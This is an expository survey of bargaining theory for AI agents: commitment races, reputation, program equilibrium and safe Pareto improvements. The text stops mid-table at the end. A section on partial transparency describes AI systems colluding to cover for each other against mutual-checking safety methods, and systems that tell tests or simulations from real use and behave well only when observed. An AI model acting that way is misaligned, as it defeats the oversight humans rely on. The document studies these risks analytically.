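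Suppose two AI systems will divide a resource, and each can either lock in a demand for 60% or wait. If only one locks in, it gets 60% and the other gets 40%. If both wait, they get 50% each, and if both lock in, they get nothing. Let r be one system's estimate of the probability that the other has locked in. Its expected share, in percent, is 60(1 − r) if it locks in and 40r + 50(1 − r) = 50 − 10r if it waits, so locking in is better if r is below 20%.

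If both systems put r at 10%, each expects 54% from locking in and 49% from waiting. Both lock in, their demands add up to 120%, and they get nothing. Either would now accept 40%, but neither can change its demand. More investigation would have revealed the danger, but if a system is known to investigate first, its rival can safely lock in 60%, so the system can expect to get only 40%.

Even systems that aren't greedy can end up in this position. In Kokotajlo's example, two AI systems each commit to punishing anyone who bullies them. One regards any demand above the Nash solution as bullying, and the other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. When they meet years later, their commitments lock them into war. In the earlier example of dividing 10 when the second player can receive at most 5, a first player who follows Kalai–Smorodinsky would claim 6.67 and a second who follows Nash would claim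 5, so each would think the other was demanding too much.

Human bargainers have a milder form of this difficulty. Crawford (2013), in *Behavioural Economics*, describes Roth's experiments, in which pairs divided lottery tickets, typically for prizes of $5 and $20. They could split the tickets evenly or equalise their expected winnings by giving 80% of the tickets to the player with the smaller prize. Disagreement rates ranged from 8% to 33% across the experiments and were highest when both players knew enough to apply more than one standard, or were unsure what the other knew.

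Kokotajlo argues that even intelligent systems may fail to foresee the disaster and commit to something more sensible, because the incentive to commit early could make them act before they are wise enough to do so. He also argues that brutal threats could be more common among AI systems than among people, because software could make commitments more easily and more credibly, and some AI systems might have less to fear from retaliation. He was not certain that the problem was big, and described his claims as "vaguely stated and weakly held".

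### Commitments that bind after a delay

One remedy is to let agents withdraw their commitments. Suppose a shared registry records when each driver commits, but the commitment becomes binding only a minute later. During that minute, only the driver who committed second may promise to withdraw if the first stands firm. This makes it clear who should yield, so the drivers avoid a crash.

The drivers still have to compete for first place, which is worth 5 instead of 1, and the one with the faster connection may win. A registry could assign priority by lot instead, but the drivers would have to agree on the odds and be unable to make binding commitments elsewhere. A driver in second place might also refuse to withdraw, hoping the first will lose their nerve.

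In dividing a sum, the right to withdraw also encourages high demands. In the calculation above, a player with only a 20% chance of being stuck did better to claim 6 than 5. If players can always withdraw without penalty, they risk nothing by making an opening demand, and the other side learns little from it about what they will finally accept. The players then have to settle the division just before the deadline.

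Commitments that expire can work better if the players already have a fixed order of moves. In Miettinen and Perea (2015), *Commitment in Alternating Offers Bargaining*, players take turns making offers, and both can make new commitments at the start of each round. They agree immediately, because the proposer has no reason to make a costly commitment and the responder commits to the largest share the proposer will tolerate. With many possible rounds, negligible commitment costs and a discount factor of δ = 0.9, the responder gets about 53%, the share that the first proposer gets in Rubinstein's model without commitments. The order of offers determines who gets the larger share, so players who could choose the order would have to bargain over it. In Ellingsen and Miettinen (2014), *Tough negotiations*, commitments instead wear off at random times, which leads to a war of attrition.

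### Updateless decision rules

Another proposal is to build agents that don't give in to a commitment just because they learn of it. An updateless agent follows the policy that would have looked best before it received any information about its situation. In Chicken, it might go straight even after seeing the other driver throw out the steering wheel, because a driver who foresees this response has no reason to throw the wheel out.

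Whether this policy is better than always yielding depends on the other drivers. Suppose a share s of them would foresee the resistance and agree to a coin toss, while the rest would commit anyway. Resisting is worth 3s − 5(1 − s), or 8s − 5. Always yielding is worth 1, since everyone would then commit. Resisting is better only if s is above 75%, and an agent that has not yet learned anything about the others must rely on its initial beliefs about s.

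Two updateless agents can still crash if each expects the other to adapt. Kokotajlo compares becoming updateless to making many commitments at once, so agents may also race to become updateless. If they do so before thinking carefully about bargaining, they may lock in bad policies.

A milder policy is to resist only some of the time. An agent that considers an even split fair could accept a demand for 60% of the sum 80% of the time. The demander would then expect 48% on average and do better by asking for 50%. But this works only if the demander can predict the policy and cares more about its payoff than about its own idea of fairness. If the demander believes it deserves 60% and keeps asking for that much, the two agents will fail to agree one time in five.

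### Leaving the problem to superintelligence

*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025) argues that an artificial superintelligence (ASI) would not need to hurry to commit. An agent loses its advantage only when it learns what the other has committed to, so it can think for as long as it likes if it avoids finding out. It can then choose a demand likely to be compatible with the other's, such as 49% of the sum.

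The essay also proposes making a small overlap cheap. If both agents demand 51%, each destroys whatever the other has above 49%, and then another half a percentage point for every point by which its own share falls short of 51%. Both end up with 47%. (Safe Pareto improvements also aim to make failed bargaining less costly.)

The same rule gives much worse results for larger overlaps. If both agents demand 60%, each gets only 20%, and if both demand two thirds or more, they get nothing. They therefore still need to guess nearly the same division without seeing each other's demands. Two identical agents could aim for 50%, but agents with different needs or different ideas of fairness have no obvious target.

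The essay's author later found what might be a fatal flaw. An agent could decide to yield to rivals that made stubborn demands before they could have known it would yield. Yielding would spare the agent a harmful conflict, and it could not have encouraged those rivals to be stubborn. But if agents adopt this exception, being stubborn first benefits an agent again, provided that agent doesn't know it does. A reader replied that refusing an unfair demand can still deter agents from becoming stubborn in the first place. The author thought this might be right, but it requires that even a fairly simple agent could anticipate the refusal when choosing whether to become stubborn.

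## Reputation for toughness in bargaining

A player who can't make a binding commitment may still be predictable, because others have seen how that player acted before. A reputation for returning cooperation helps both players in the Prisoner's Dilemma, but in Chicken and in dividing a sum, a player benefits instead from a reputation for refusing to yield. If both sides try to build that reputation, they can waste much of what they are bargaining over.

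### A reputation for returning cooperation

The earlier arguments for reciprocity assumed that nobody knows which round is the last. If the players do know, both should defect in the last round because nothing follows it, so neither has a reason to cooperate in the round before, and so on back to the first. Yet people in experiments often cooperate for many rounds in such games.

Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues (1982) explained this in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* by assuming that the second player thinks there is a small probability p that the first can only play tit-for-tat. If a rational first player ever departs from tit-for-tat, the second learns that the first is rational, and both defect from then on. A rational first player therefore has a reason to keep imitating tit-for-tat.

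The second player has a reason to cooperate too. Suppose n rounds remain and the second player cooperates until the first defects, then defects for good. Against a real tit-for-tat player, this strategy earns 3 a round instead of the 1 from mutual defection, for a total gain of 2n. Against a rational first player, it loses at most 1, in the single round when the second player cooperates alone. If p is the probability that the first player really plays tit-for-tat, the expected gain is at least 2np − 1. With p = 1%, this is positive if more than 50 rounds remain.

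On the payoffs used here, the proof by Kreps and colleagues implies that neither player defects while more than 3 + 6/p rounds remain. This excludes any equilibrium if another would leave one player better off and the other no worse off. With p = 1%, the threshold is 603 rounds, so in a game of 1,000 rounds both players cooperate for at least the first 397. Kreps and colleagues note that their bounds are loose, so cooperation may last much longer. Andreoni and Miller, in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, tested the theory in the laboratory and found that it appeared to predict behaviour well.

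The result depends on what the players suspect about each other. In a second version, each thinks the other might prefer mutual cooperation to exploiting a partner. Long cooperation is then an equilibrium, but there are also equilibria without it, as in the Stag Hunt, and the players cooperate only if each expects the other to.

Reputation can also work among strangers. In indirect reciprocity, people cooperate with those who have a record of cooperating with others. Suppose players meet a new partner every round, cooperate with anyone they don't know to be a cheat, and defect against known cheats. If each partner has heard of a player's cheating with probability k, a cheat who keeps defecting averages 5 − 4k a round. Cooperating is at least as good if

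$$\frac{3}{1-\delta}\;\ge\;5+\frac{\delta(5-4k)}{1-\delta},$$

which simplifies to kδ ≥ 1/2. With δ = 0.9, the news must reach at least 56% of later partners. They also need to know why someone defected, since refusing to cooperate with a cheat isn't cheating. But they have little trouble agreeing on which action counts as good conduct, because the game has only one candidate.

### Fighting early rivals to deter later ones

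A driver with a reputation for swerving gets 1 in Chicken, because everyone else goes straight. Economists first worked out the value of the opposite reputation for firms that face new competitors. In a game devised by Reinhard Selten, a chain store meets one potential rival after another, each in a different town. With suitable numbers, the payoffs in each town are:

| Outcome | Rival | Chain store |
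|---|---|---|
| Rival stays out | 0 | 2 |
| Rival enters, store shares the market | 0.5 | 0 |
| Rival enters, store starts a price war | −0.5 | −1 |

Selten pointed out that fighting the first few rivals won't scare off the rest, for the same reason that cooperation fails when the last round is known. In the last town, the store has no one left to scare, so it will share the market there whatever it did before. Fighting in the second-last town is therefore pointless, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier town, back to the first. He called this the chain-store paradox because fighting early seems like the obvious strategy.

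Kreps and Wilson (1982), in *Reputation and Imperfect Information*, again added a small chance that the store enjoys fighting. On the payoffs above, a rival enters only if the chance of a price war is at most one half. A store that enjoys fighting would certainly fight, so if the store does fight, Bayes' rule at least doubles the probability that it enjoys fighting. Starting from one in a thousand, ten doublings would take this probability past 100%, so at most ten rivals can ever find it worthwhile to enter. With more than ten towns to go, rivals stay out, and even a store that hates price wars would fight any that entered.

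Milgrom and Roberts (1982), in *Predation, Reputation, and Entry Deterrence*, reached a similar conclusion for a firm that always loses money by fighting, as long as its rivals suspect it might be following a fixed rule. They suggest that fierce price wars with Maxwell House may have helped persuade Procter & Gamble not to bring its Folger's coffee to New York City. Outsiders can't easily tell, though, whether a firm is cutting prices to frighten future rivals or to beat the present one.

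### What a patient player can secure

Levine and Fudenberg (1989), in *Reputation and Equilibrium Selection in Games with a Patient Player*, generalised the argument. One long-lived player meets a series of opponents who each play once and know what happened before. The opponents give some positive probability, however small, to the long-lived player being a type that always takes the action that player would most like to commit to. If the long-lived player is patient enough, that player then gets nearly as much in every Nash equilibrium as they would by committing first. Manea, in *Reputation*, contrasts this with the same game without such types, where a folk theorem allows a wide range of payoffs.

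In Chicken, the best commitment is to go straight, which is worth 5. An opponent goes straight only if they think the chance that the driver will go straight is 25% or less. Each crash therefore raises opponents' estimate of the probability that the driver always goes straight at least fourfold. If that estimate starts at 1%, it is at least 4% after one crash, 16% after two and 64% after three, and from then on every opponent swerves.

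So a driver who always goes straight crashes at most three times. Even if all three crashes come first, the average payoff is

$$-5(1-\delta^3)+5\delta^3=10\delta^3-5,$$

which is 2.29 with δ = 0.9 and 4.70 with δ = 0.99. A rational driver can follow the same policy, and therefore gets at least this much in any equilibrium.

Reputation solves the selection problem here by giving the long-lived driver the better outcome every time. In Battle of the Sexes, the long-lived player would likewise always get their favourite concert, worth 3. In the Stag Hunt, a reputation for hunting stag is worth 4 to both players. But a reputation for cooperating is useless in the Prisoner's Dilemma, because someone who plays only once defects against a known cooperator. The long-lived player can do no better than a reputation for defecting, worth 1. Indirect reciprocity avoids this problem only because the partners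 also have reputations to protect.

The driver also has to survive the crashes. *Reputation in the Shadow of Exit* (2024) examines games that can end early, such as when a successful currency attack topples a central bank. A bound on the number of fights is of little help to a player who may be forced out before reaching it. If each crash had an even chance of putting the driver out of the game for good, only one driver in eight would survive three crashes.

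### Two bargainers who might be obstinate

Short-lived opponents have no reason to build a reputation. Kreps and Wilson also considered a store that faces the same rival repeatedly, with each unsure whether the other has a taste for fighting. The rival then has a reputation to protect too. The two play what Kreps and Wilson call a game of "chicken", each taking losses in the hope that the other will give up first.

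When two players bargain over how to divide a sum and only one of them might be tough, that player does as well as if everyone were certain they were tough. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Reputation Effects* presents this result as the reputational version of the Coase conjecture. *Bargaining and Reputation* (Abreu and Gul, 2000) works out what happens when both players might be tough.

Two players divide a sum of 1. An obstinate player demands a fixed share and refuses anything less. A rational player can pretend to be obstinate, but making any other offer reveals that the player is rational. If both players can make offers often, revealing this amounts to conceding, because the other player can go on pretending. The dispute therefore becomes a war of attrition, like Fearon's treaty negotiations.

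Let the demands be a₁ and a₂, which add up to more than 1, and let r₂ be the rate at which player 2 discounts the future. Player 2 can have 1 − a₁ now by conceding, so waiting costs r₂(1 − a₁) a year. If player 1 concedes instead, player 2 gets a₂, a gain of a₁ + a₂ − 1. As in Fearon's model, player 1 must concede at a rate λ₁ that makes the expected gain equal the cost:

$$\lambda_1(a_1+a_2-1)=r_2(1-a_1),\qquad\text{so}\qquad \lambda_1=\frac{r_2(1-a_1)}{a_1+a_2-1}.$$

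If both players demand 0.6 and have a discount rate of 0.1, each concedes at a rate of 0.1 × 0.4/0.2 = 0.2 a year.

Only rational players concede, so each player looks more likely to be obstinate the longer they hold out. If a player starts with a probability z of being obstinate, the other becomes certain of it after ln(1/z)/λ years, which is 23 years when z = 1% and λ = 0.2. In equilibrium, both players must become certain at the same moment. If one player's obstinacy were due to become certain first, that player, if rational, would stop conceding just before then, knowing that a rational opponent was about to give in.

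This condition leaves only one equilibrium once the players have made their demands, and it determines who must give way. Suppose player 1 has a 1% chance of being obstinate and player 2 has a 10% chance. Player 1 would become certain that player 2 is obstinate after 11.5 years, while player 2 would take 23 years to become certain about player 1. To catch up, player 1 must concede at the start with probability 90%. If player 1 doesn't concede then, the probability that player 1 is obstinate rises to 10%, the same as player 2's. A rational player 2 therefore expects 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.58, and a rational player 1 expects only 0.4.

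### Where the delay comes from

If each player has a 1% chance of being obstinate, neither concedes at the start. Their combined concession rate is 0.4 a year, so the dispute lasts about 2.5 years on average. A rational player expects to get 0.4 of the sum, the same as from conceding immediately, so the two together lose at least a fifth of it. Both players are obstinate in only one pair in 10,000, so nearly all of this loss comes from rational players who wait because the other may be about to give in.

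The loss persists even as obstinate players become rarer, if the players are exactly alike and 0.6 is the only demand they can imitate. A rational player still expects 0.4 when the chance of obstinacy is one in a million.

But Abreu and Gul show that even a slight change to this case alters the outcome. If player 2 is a little less patient, with a discount rate of 0.12 instead of 0.1, player 1 must concede at 0.24 a year to keep player 2 willing to wait, while player 2 still concedes at 0.2. Player 1's reputation therefore grows faster than player 2's, and player 2 has to make up the difference by conceding at the start.

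| Chance that each player is obstinate | Chance that player 2 concedes at once |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 54% |
| 1 in a million | 90% |
| 1 in a trillion | 99% |

So the delay does vanish in the limit, but with a small difference in patience it vanishes very slowly.

If players can imitate obstinate players who make many kinds of demands, a modest demand puts a player in a stronger position. It leaves more for the other player, who then loses more by waiting. To keep the other player willing to wait, the modest player must concede at a higher rate, and so builds a reputation faster by not conceding. As obstinate players become rare on both sides at similar rates, rational players choose demands that are almost compatible. Player 1's share approaches r₂/(r₁ + r₂), which is about 55% in the example above and exactly half if both players are equally patient.

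This answers the selection problem, since it leads to one efficient division out of many possible ones. But it requires a lot of shared knowledge, because the players must know each other's patience and agree on how likely each of them is to be obstinate. If each player thinks they have a 10% chance of seeming obstinate and the other has a 1% chance, both will hold out, expecting the other to concede immediately.

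The kind of obstinacy also matters. Abreu and Gul give the example of a player who demands a certain share but would accept 80% of it. With such players, the outcome could again depend on who makes offers and when. They also admit that a critic could object to letting slight irrationality decide the outcome, just as they object to the role of slight impatience in Rubinstein's model.

### Obstinacy in the laboratory

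Embrey, Frechette and Lehrer (2015), in *Bargaining and Reputation*, tested Abreu and Gul's model in a series of experiments that introduced obstinate bargainers. Other subjects imitated them, as the theory predicts, though some instead opened with demands low enough to satisfy an obstinate opponent. But subjects made aggressive demands more often than the theory predicts, and their conflicts lasted longer. They evidently saw the advantage of looking obstinate but were worse than the theory's rational players at avoiding the conflict it causes.

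The bargainers' gender also made a difference. In *Gender differences in bargaining with asymmetric information*, Malik, Mihm and colleagues ran another experiment based on the same model. Men imitated obstinate bargainers more often than women did when players didn't know each other's gender, but not when they knew it. Pairs of men also took longer to agree than other pairs. The theory can explain such differences only by differences in patience or in the probability that a bargainer is obstinate, and bargainers may well disagree about those.

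### A reputation for fairness

A bargainer could also build a reputation for insisting on an even split. Abreu and Gul's results give this some support, because a player who demands just under half can secure very nearly that much when both players are equally patient and obstinate types are rare. This is still a reputation for refusing to accept less, but the demand leaves the other side enough that it will settle quickly.

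Fairness is less advantageous when opponents tolerate more unfairness. Suppose a driver in Chicken always follows a fair coin toss about who yields, and opponents go along with it. The driver averages 3. A driver with a reputation for going straight gets 5 from opponents who yield and −5 from the share s who would rather crash, for an average of 5 − 10s. Fairness is therefore the better policy only if s is above 20%.

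Each of those opponents gives up 6 by crashing instead of swerving. They might do it out of anger, to protect their own reputation, or because their community thinks badly of people who give in to bullies. Whatever their motive, they can deter tough drivers without also punishing fair ones only if they can tell the two apart. This is easy enough in symmetric games, since an even split is the obvious standard.

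The asymmetric Battle of the Sexes is harder, because always insisting on Stravinsky is fair by one standard and bullying by another. If a community is evenly divided between these standards, half of a player's later partners will disapprove whichever one the player follows, so their disapproval gives the player no reason to prefer either standard. Indirect reciprocity can enforce a standard of fairness only if the community already agrees on it.

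People who sincerely believe in different standards are also more common than Abreu and Gul's obstinate players. Suppose the two sides' favourite standards are incompatible, as in the earlier problem of dividing 10 with a cap on the second player's share. If half of the people in each position would never accept less than their favourite standard gives them, a quarter of all pairs would never reach agreement, and rational players would have good reason to pretend to be equally principled.

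## Programs that read each other's code

Players rely on reputation because they can't see how someone will act. If each player instead hands the decision to a computer program that the other player's program can read, neither player needs a track record. This makes cooperation possible in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma without a court to enforce it. But it also increases the number of outcomes that players have to choose among.

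### A program that cooperates with its copy

In a program game, each player submits a program at the same time. Each program receives the others' code as input and outputs an action, or a lottery over actions, in an ordinary game. The programs form a program equilibrium if no player gains by submitting a different program.

*Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) applied this idea to the Prisoner's Dilemma with a short program that cooperates if the other program's text is identical to its own and defects otherwise. The economist Preston McAfee had described such a program in 1984. If both players submit it, both programs cooperate and each player gets 3. If one player submits anything else, the other's program defects and the player who deviated gets at most 1, so mutual cooperation is an equilibrium.

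Comparing texts avoids a problem with conditional promises, which may be compatible with no outcome or with more than one. Kalai, Kalai and colleagues (2010), in *A commitment folk theorem*, imagine two shops that each advertise a price of $500 but promise to undercut any competitor by $50. No pair of prices fits both advertisements. If two players in a Prisoner's Dilemma each commit to matching the other's action, both cooperating and both defecting fit the commitments. Tennenholtz's program responds to the other program's text instead of its action, so the outcome is always clear. The program doesn't need a copy of its own code for the comparison, since programmers know how to write programs that reproduce their own text, as *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) points out.

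### Cooperating with programs written differently

Exact matching is fragile. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) gives the example of a programmer who adds a comment to the code. The comment doesn't change the program's behavior, but the original program now defects against the commented version. Two people who want to cooperate but write their programs separately will almost certainly end up with mutual defection.

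One remedy is to look for a proof of what the other program will do. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014) developed this approach. A program called FairBot searches for a mathematical proof that the other program will cooperate with it. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. If the proof system proves only true statements, FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it, so it can't be exploited.

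FairBot's behavior against another FairBot is harder to work out, because each cooperates only if it can prove that the other will, which seems circular. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) sets out the solution, which uses a 1955 theorem by the logician Martin Löb. Let P be the statement that FairBot cooperates with FairBot. We can prove from the code that if P has a proof, then P is true, because the search would find the proof and FairBot would cooperate. By Löb's theorem, a formal system that can prove "if P has a proof, then P is true" can also prove P. So a proof of P exists, both programs find it, and both cooperate.

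Löb's theorem is surprising, but its proof is short. Logicians can construct a sentence L that is equivalent to "if L has a proof, then P is true". Suppose L has a proof. Then the system can prove "if L has a proof, then P is true", and it can also prove that L has a proof, so it can prove P. The code makes P true if P has a proof, so P is true. This shows that if L has a proof, then P is true, which is equivalent to L. We have therefore proved L, and P follows.

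The result also holds for programs that, like any real program, can check only proofs up to some length, if the limit is high enough. Critch, Dennis and Russell's *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (2022) presents pairs of programs that unexpectedly cooperate and others that unexpectedly defect. It leaves open what happens when a FairBot with a length limit meets its mirror image, a program that cooperates unless it can prove that the other will defect. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) proves that FairBot defects and its mirror image cooperates. Swapping "cooperate" and "defect" turns each program into the other, so they must take opposite actions, and FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects.

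The other remedy is simulation. *Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) proposed a program that cooperates with a small probability ε. Otherwise, it simulates how the other program would play against it and copies that move. When two such programs meet, each simulation may start another, but every run has a chance ε of ending the chain. With ε = 5%, a chain lasts 20 runs on average and always ends in cooperation.

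Oesterheld compares this program to tit-for-tat, and the two are closely alike under the payoffs used here. Suppose a player submits a program that defects with a small probability x. The player gains 2x on average, because defecting yields 5 instead of 3. But the simulations also pick up these defections, so the other program defects with probability (1 − ε)x, and the player loses 3 each time it does. The player therefore doesn't gain from defecting if 1 − ε is at least 2/3. Tit-for-tat needed a discount factor of at least 2/3 for the same reason.

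Simulation is also practical because a program can run code that it couldn't analyse. With three players, simulation needs an extra device, because each run would otherwise start two more and the number of runs could grow exponentially. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) generalises the approach to more players.

### More equilibria than before

Tennenholtz's program can support many outcomes besides mutual cooperation. The players can all submit the same program, which plays its part in a chosen outcome if the other programs are identical to it. If one player submits a different program, the remaining programs hold that player to the lowest payoff they can. Tennenholtz proved that such program equilibria can yield any payoffs that the players could reach by randomising independently, provided that each player gets at least this lowest payoff. The folk theorem for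 repeated games has much the same condition, but here the players meet only once.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, for example, both players could submit the same program, which, when facing its copy, defects one time in three as player 1 and always cooperates as player 2. The average payoffs are 3.67 for player 1 and 2 for player 2, the same as in the lopsided cycle described earlier for the repeated game. Player 2 would get at most 1 by submitting any other program, so this too is an equilibrium.

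In Battle of the Sexes, players who randomise independently often go to different concerts, so if they are to do equally well, they can average at most 1.25 each. Kalai and colleagues avoided this by letting the players' commitments produce a joint lottery. Each player submits a number between 0 and 1 along with the commitment, and the fractional part of the sum decides the outcome. This works like the earlier method of saying "odd" or "even", but it can produce a lottery with any probabilities. Equal chances of each concert give each player an average of 2.5. The paper's theorem covers every two-player game and every lottery over outcomes that gives both players at least what they can guarantee themselves. Players can also take part without committing to anything.

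The players can now enforce any reasonable agreement, but nothing determines which one they will enforce. In Chicken, both swerving becomes an equilibrium, which helps drivers who want the even outcome, but the two equilibria in which one driver yields remain. Duclaux and colleagues prove that every equilibrium in which players don't randomise survives no matter how much the programs can see of each other, because a program can always ignore what it reads. In the demand game, where the lowest payoff is 0, even a wasteful division in which both players claim 3 of the 10 becomes an equilibrium.

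Kalai and colleagues recognise this difficulty and compare their commitments to contracts in an estate agent's office. A buyer and a seller can each sign any of many forms, but the sale goes through only if both sign the same one, which they are unlikely to do without talking. Ordinary house sales support their view that conversation would usually solve this, although the buyer and seller will still want different prices.

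### Perfect transparency and no deal

Suppose two people submit programs to divide 10 in the demand game. The first line of each program states the share its owner considers fair for themselves, and each program reads the other's first line. If the two shares add up to 10 or less, each program claims its owner's share. Otherwise each claims the whole 10, which leaves the other with nothing. Each program also claims 10 against any program that isn't built this way.

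If both owners write 5, they split the sum evenly, and neither could do better with a different program. One writing 6 and the other writing 4 is also an equilibrium. But suppose the first owner thinks an even split is fair, while the second thinks 6–4 in their own favour is fair because they need the money more. Their programs then contain a 5 and a 6. Each program reads the other correctly, finds that the shares add up to 11, and claims 10, so both owners get nothing.

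| | Second owner writes 4 | Second owner writes 5 | Second owner writes 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **First owner writes 4** | 4, 4 | 4, 5 | 4, 6 |
| **First owner writes 5** | 5, 4 | 5, 5 | 0, 0 |
| **First owner writes 6** | 6, 4 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

These payoffs are the same as in the original demand game, with first lines in place of claims. The owners still face the same bargaining problem, now when they choose their programs. Proofs or simulations would not solve it. Those methods let programs cooperate even when their code is written differently, but these two programs are designed to achieve different outcomes.

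The first owner could make their program more flexible by adding a line that accepts 4 from any program that will never settle for less than 6. But this would give the second owner a good reason to submit such a program, as in a commitment race.

*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2025) gives an example in which two AI assistants schedule a meeting for their owners. Slot 1 is worth 3 to the first owner and 1 to the second, slot 2 is worth 1 and 3, and slot 3 is worth 1 to each. The meeting happens only if both assistants choose the same slot. An insistent program always chooses its owner's favourite slot. A flexible program does the same unless the other program is insistent, in which case it accepts the other owner's favourite. If q is the probability that the other program is flexible, insisting has an expected value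 of 3q. Flexibility has an expected value of 1 − q, because two flexible programs choose different slots. Insisting is therefore better if q is above 1/4. If both owners believe it is, they both submit insistent programs and the meeting doesn't happen.

The programs in this example can read each other, but their owners had to write them first, working from guesses. DiGiovanni and colleagues note that research on program games has mostly studied the equilibria and not the failure to reach one. They propose a program that can renegotiate after a clash. Owners who could revise their programs after reading the other side's would avoid mistakes of this kind, but deciding who revises would reopen the same dispute.

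### Secrets that the code doesn't show

The owners in these examples knew each other's payoffs. In practice, bargaining often fails because one side has private information, such as the strength of its army. A program's code can reveal how it will respond to each situation without revealing which situation its owner is in.

*Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) studies two countries on the verge of war over a territory. Country 1 offers a division, and country 2 either accepts it or fights. Suppose the territory is worth 1, each side loses 0.1 by fighting, and country 2 wins with probability 60% if its army is strong and 30% if it is weak. Country 1 doesn't know which. A strong country 2 expects 0.5 from fighting and a weak one expects 0.2. If country 1 thinks the chance of a strong army is below 60%, it does best to offer 0.2 and risk a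 war. A strong country 2 then fights. Country 1 expects 0.3 from the war and country 2 expects 0.5, so together they get 0.2 less than they would from a peaceful division.

A strong country could let inspectors in. Often this is enough, because once strong countries disclose, refusing is a sign of weakness. But suppose the inspectors would also discover a weak point, and an attack on it would reduce country 2's payoff by another 0.15. After the inspection, country 2 would get an offer of 0.5 but end up with 0.35, so it prefers to refuse inspection and fight.

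DiGiovanni and Clifton's solution is a program that discloses information only if the other program will use it in an agreed way. Country 2 could open its bases only to a program that is bound to offer a strong country 0.6 and not exploit the weak point. Country 1 then gets 0.4, and each country does 0.1 better than in a war. Conditional commitment would not achieve this without verified disclosure, because a weak country would pretend to be strong. *A folk theorem for Bayesian games with commitment* (2013) showed that such commitments reach only outcomes in which nobody gains by misrepresenting their private information. DiGiovanni and Clifton prove a folk theorem for conditional disclosure without that restriction, so every efficient outcome that gives each player enough becomes an equilibrium. They also built a version of Oesterheld's simulating program that discloses and acts in this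 way, but it is slightly exploitable.

This repairs a failure that transparency about strategy alone can't, but the countries still have to divide what they save by not fighting. With a strong army on the other side, any share for country 2 between 0.5 and 0.7 leaves both countries at least as well off as war. If one program discloses only for a share of 0.65 and the other offers only 0.55, the countries would still go to war. DiGiovanni and Clifton warn that when several outcomes are efficient and arguably fair, developers will need to coordinate on a target outcome or make their programs flexible about it.

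### Partial transparency and collusion

Duclaux and colleagues ask what happens when programs can see only part of each other. They are concerned about safety methods that rely on AI systems checking one another, because these methods fail if the systems cover for each other. When each system has an incentive to report the other, the two face a Prisoner's Dilemma in which mutual cooperation is collusion.

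In this model, a program receives a probability distribution over the programs it might be facing. If players can change what their programs do without changing what the other side observes, transparency has no effect, and the equilibria in which no player randomises lead to the same outcomes as in the ordinary game. Testing an AI system from outside has the same weakness if the system can distinguish tests from real use, because it can then behave well in tests and badly elsewhere.

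The experiments used eight programs, including FairBot, programs that always cooperate or always defect, and several that simulate their opponents. Mutual cooperation paid 2 each and mutual defection 0. With full transparency, the equilibria fell into three groups. One had full cooperation, one had cooperation in 11 of 18 cases and a payoff of 1.5, and one had only defection. Duclaux and colleagues then simulated populations in which programs with higher payoffs became more common. Every population ended in full cooperation. (A few of the pairings depend on an unsolved problem about the lengths of proofs. When the simulations assumed the opposite answer, 96% of populations still did so.)

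When programs had only partial information about their opponents, cooperation emerged at a sharp threshold. In one set of runs, programs cooperated only if they assigned at least 80% probability to facing a program they would cooperate with. When a signal removed 47% of the uncertainty about the opponent's identity, every equilibrium was mutual defection. At 48%, a fully cooperative equilibrium appeared, and every simulated population reached it. Programs that required a higher probability needed more transparency to cooperate, and those that required certainty needed full transparency.

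These results are good evidence that transparency helps players enforce cooperation, whether or not that cooperation is desirable. They are weaker evidence about equilibrium selection, because all the experiments used the Prisoner's Dilemma. In that game, both players prefer full cooperation to the other two kinds of equilibrium, so a population in which higher-payoff strategies spread has an obvious equilibrium to move toward. Two AI systems that both wanted to collude but preferred different ways of doing it would be playing something closer to Battle of the Sexes.

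### Could real AI systems be this transparent?

Some existing institutions resemble programs that read each other's code. Critch and colleagues mention companies that read each other's bylaws. DiGiovanni and colleagues suggest smart contracts, which are blockchain programs that carry out transactions automatically, and climate laws that bind a country only if other countries pass matching ones. These work because the commitment covers a narrow action and anyone can check the text.

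An AI system built on a neural network is much harder to read. Its commitments may be hidden among a huge number of parameters, and DiGiovanni and Clifton doubt that separately trained systems could understand each other's commitments unless their developers deliberately coordinated. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) also warns that revealing source code may be impractical and that different developers' commitments may be incompatible. Duclaux and colleagues hope that research on how neural networks work internally will narrow the gap between their toy programs and language models.

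Simulation looks more promising, since one system can run another without understanding it. But a system that recognises a simulation could cooperate in it and then defect in the real interaction. DiGiovanni and Clifton prevent this in their model by hiding each program's depth in the chain of simulations. Doing the same for a capable AI system would require a simulation it couldn't tell from the real interaction.

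Sharing code raises two practical problems. Each side needs proof that the code it has read is the code that will run, and the code may reveal secrets as well as the strategy. DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest placing copies of both systems in a secure box, where they can inspect each other fully but can report only the agreed results. If a copy tries to send out anything else, the box deletes its contents. The developers would first have to agree on the box, but that may be easier than agreeing on how to divide the gains.

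## Agreements that make failed bargaining less costly

Bargainers who can enforce any agreement may still make incompatible demands. A safe Pareto improvement is a change in how agents bargain that leaves none of them worse off, whichever strategies from some class they originally had. It keeps their demands unchanged but makes the conflict between them less harmful. DiGiovanni and colleagues give the example of two countries that would go to war over a territory. They could instead hold a lottery in which each country's chance of getting the territory equals its chance of winning the war. In the earlier example of a war against a country with a strong army, the lottery would leave each side 0.1 better off than fighting.

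### Changing the game that delegates play

Oesterheld and Conitzer (2022), in *Safe Pareto improvements for delegated game playing*, developed the idea for players who hand a decision to delegates. In their main example, Aliceland and Bobbesia both want a desert where geologists have found oil. Each country can send an army or only its leader, and can either demand the desert or leave it to the other. (They call this the Demand Game, but it is closer to Chicken than to Nash's demand game.)

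| | Both send armies | Both send only leaders |
|---|---|---|
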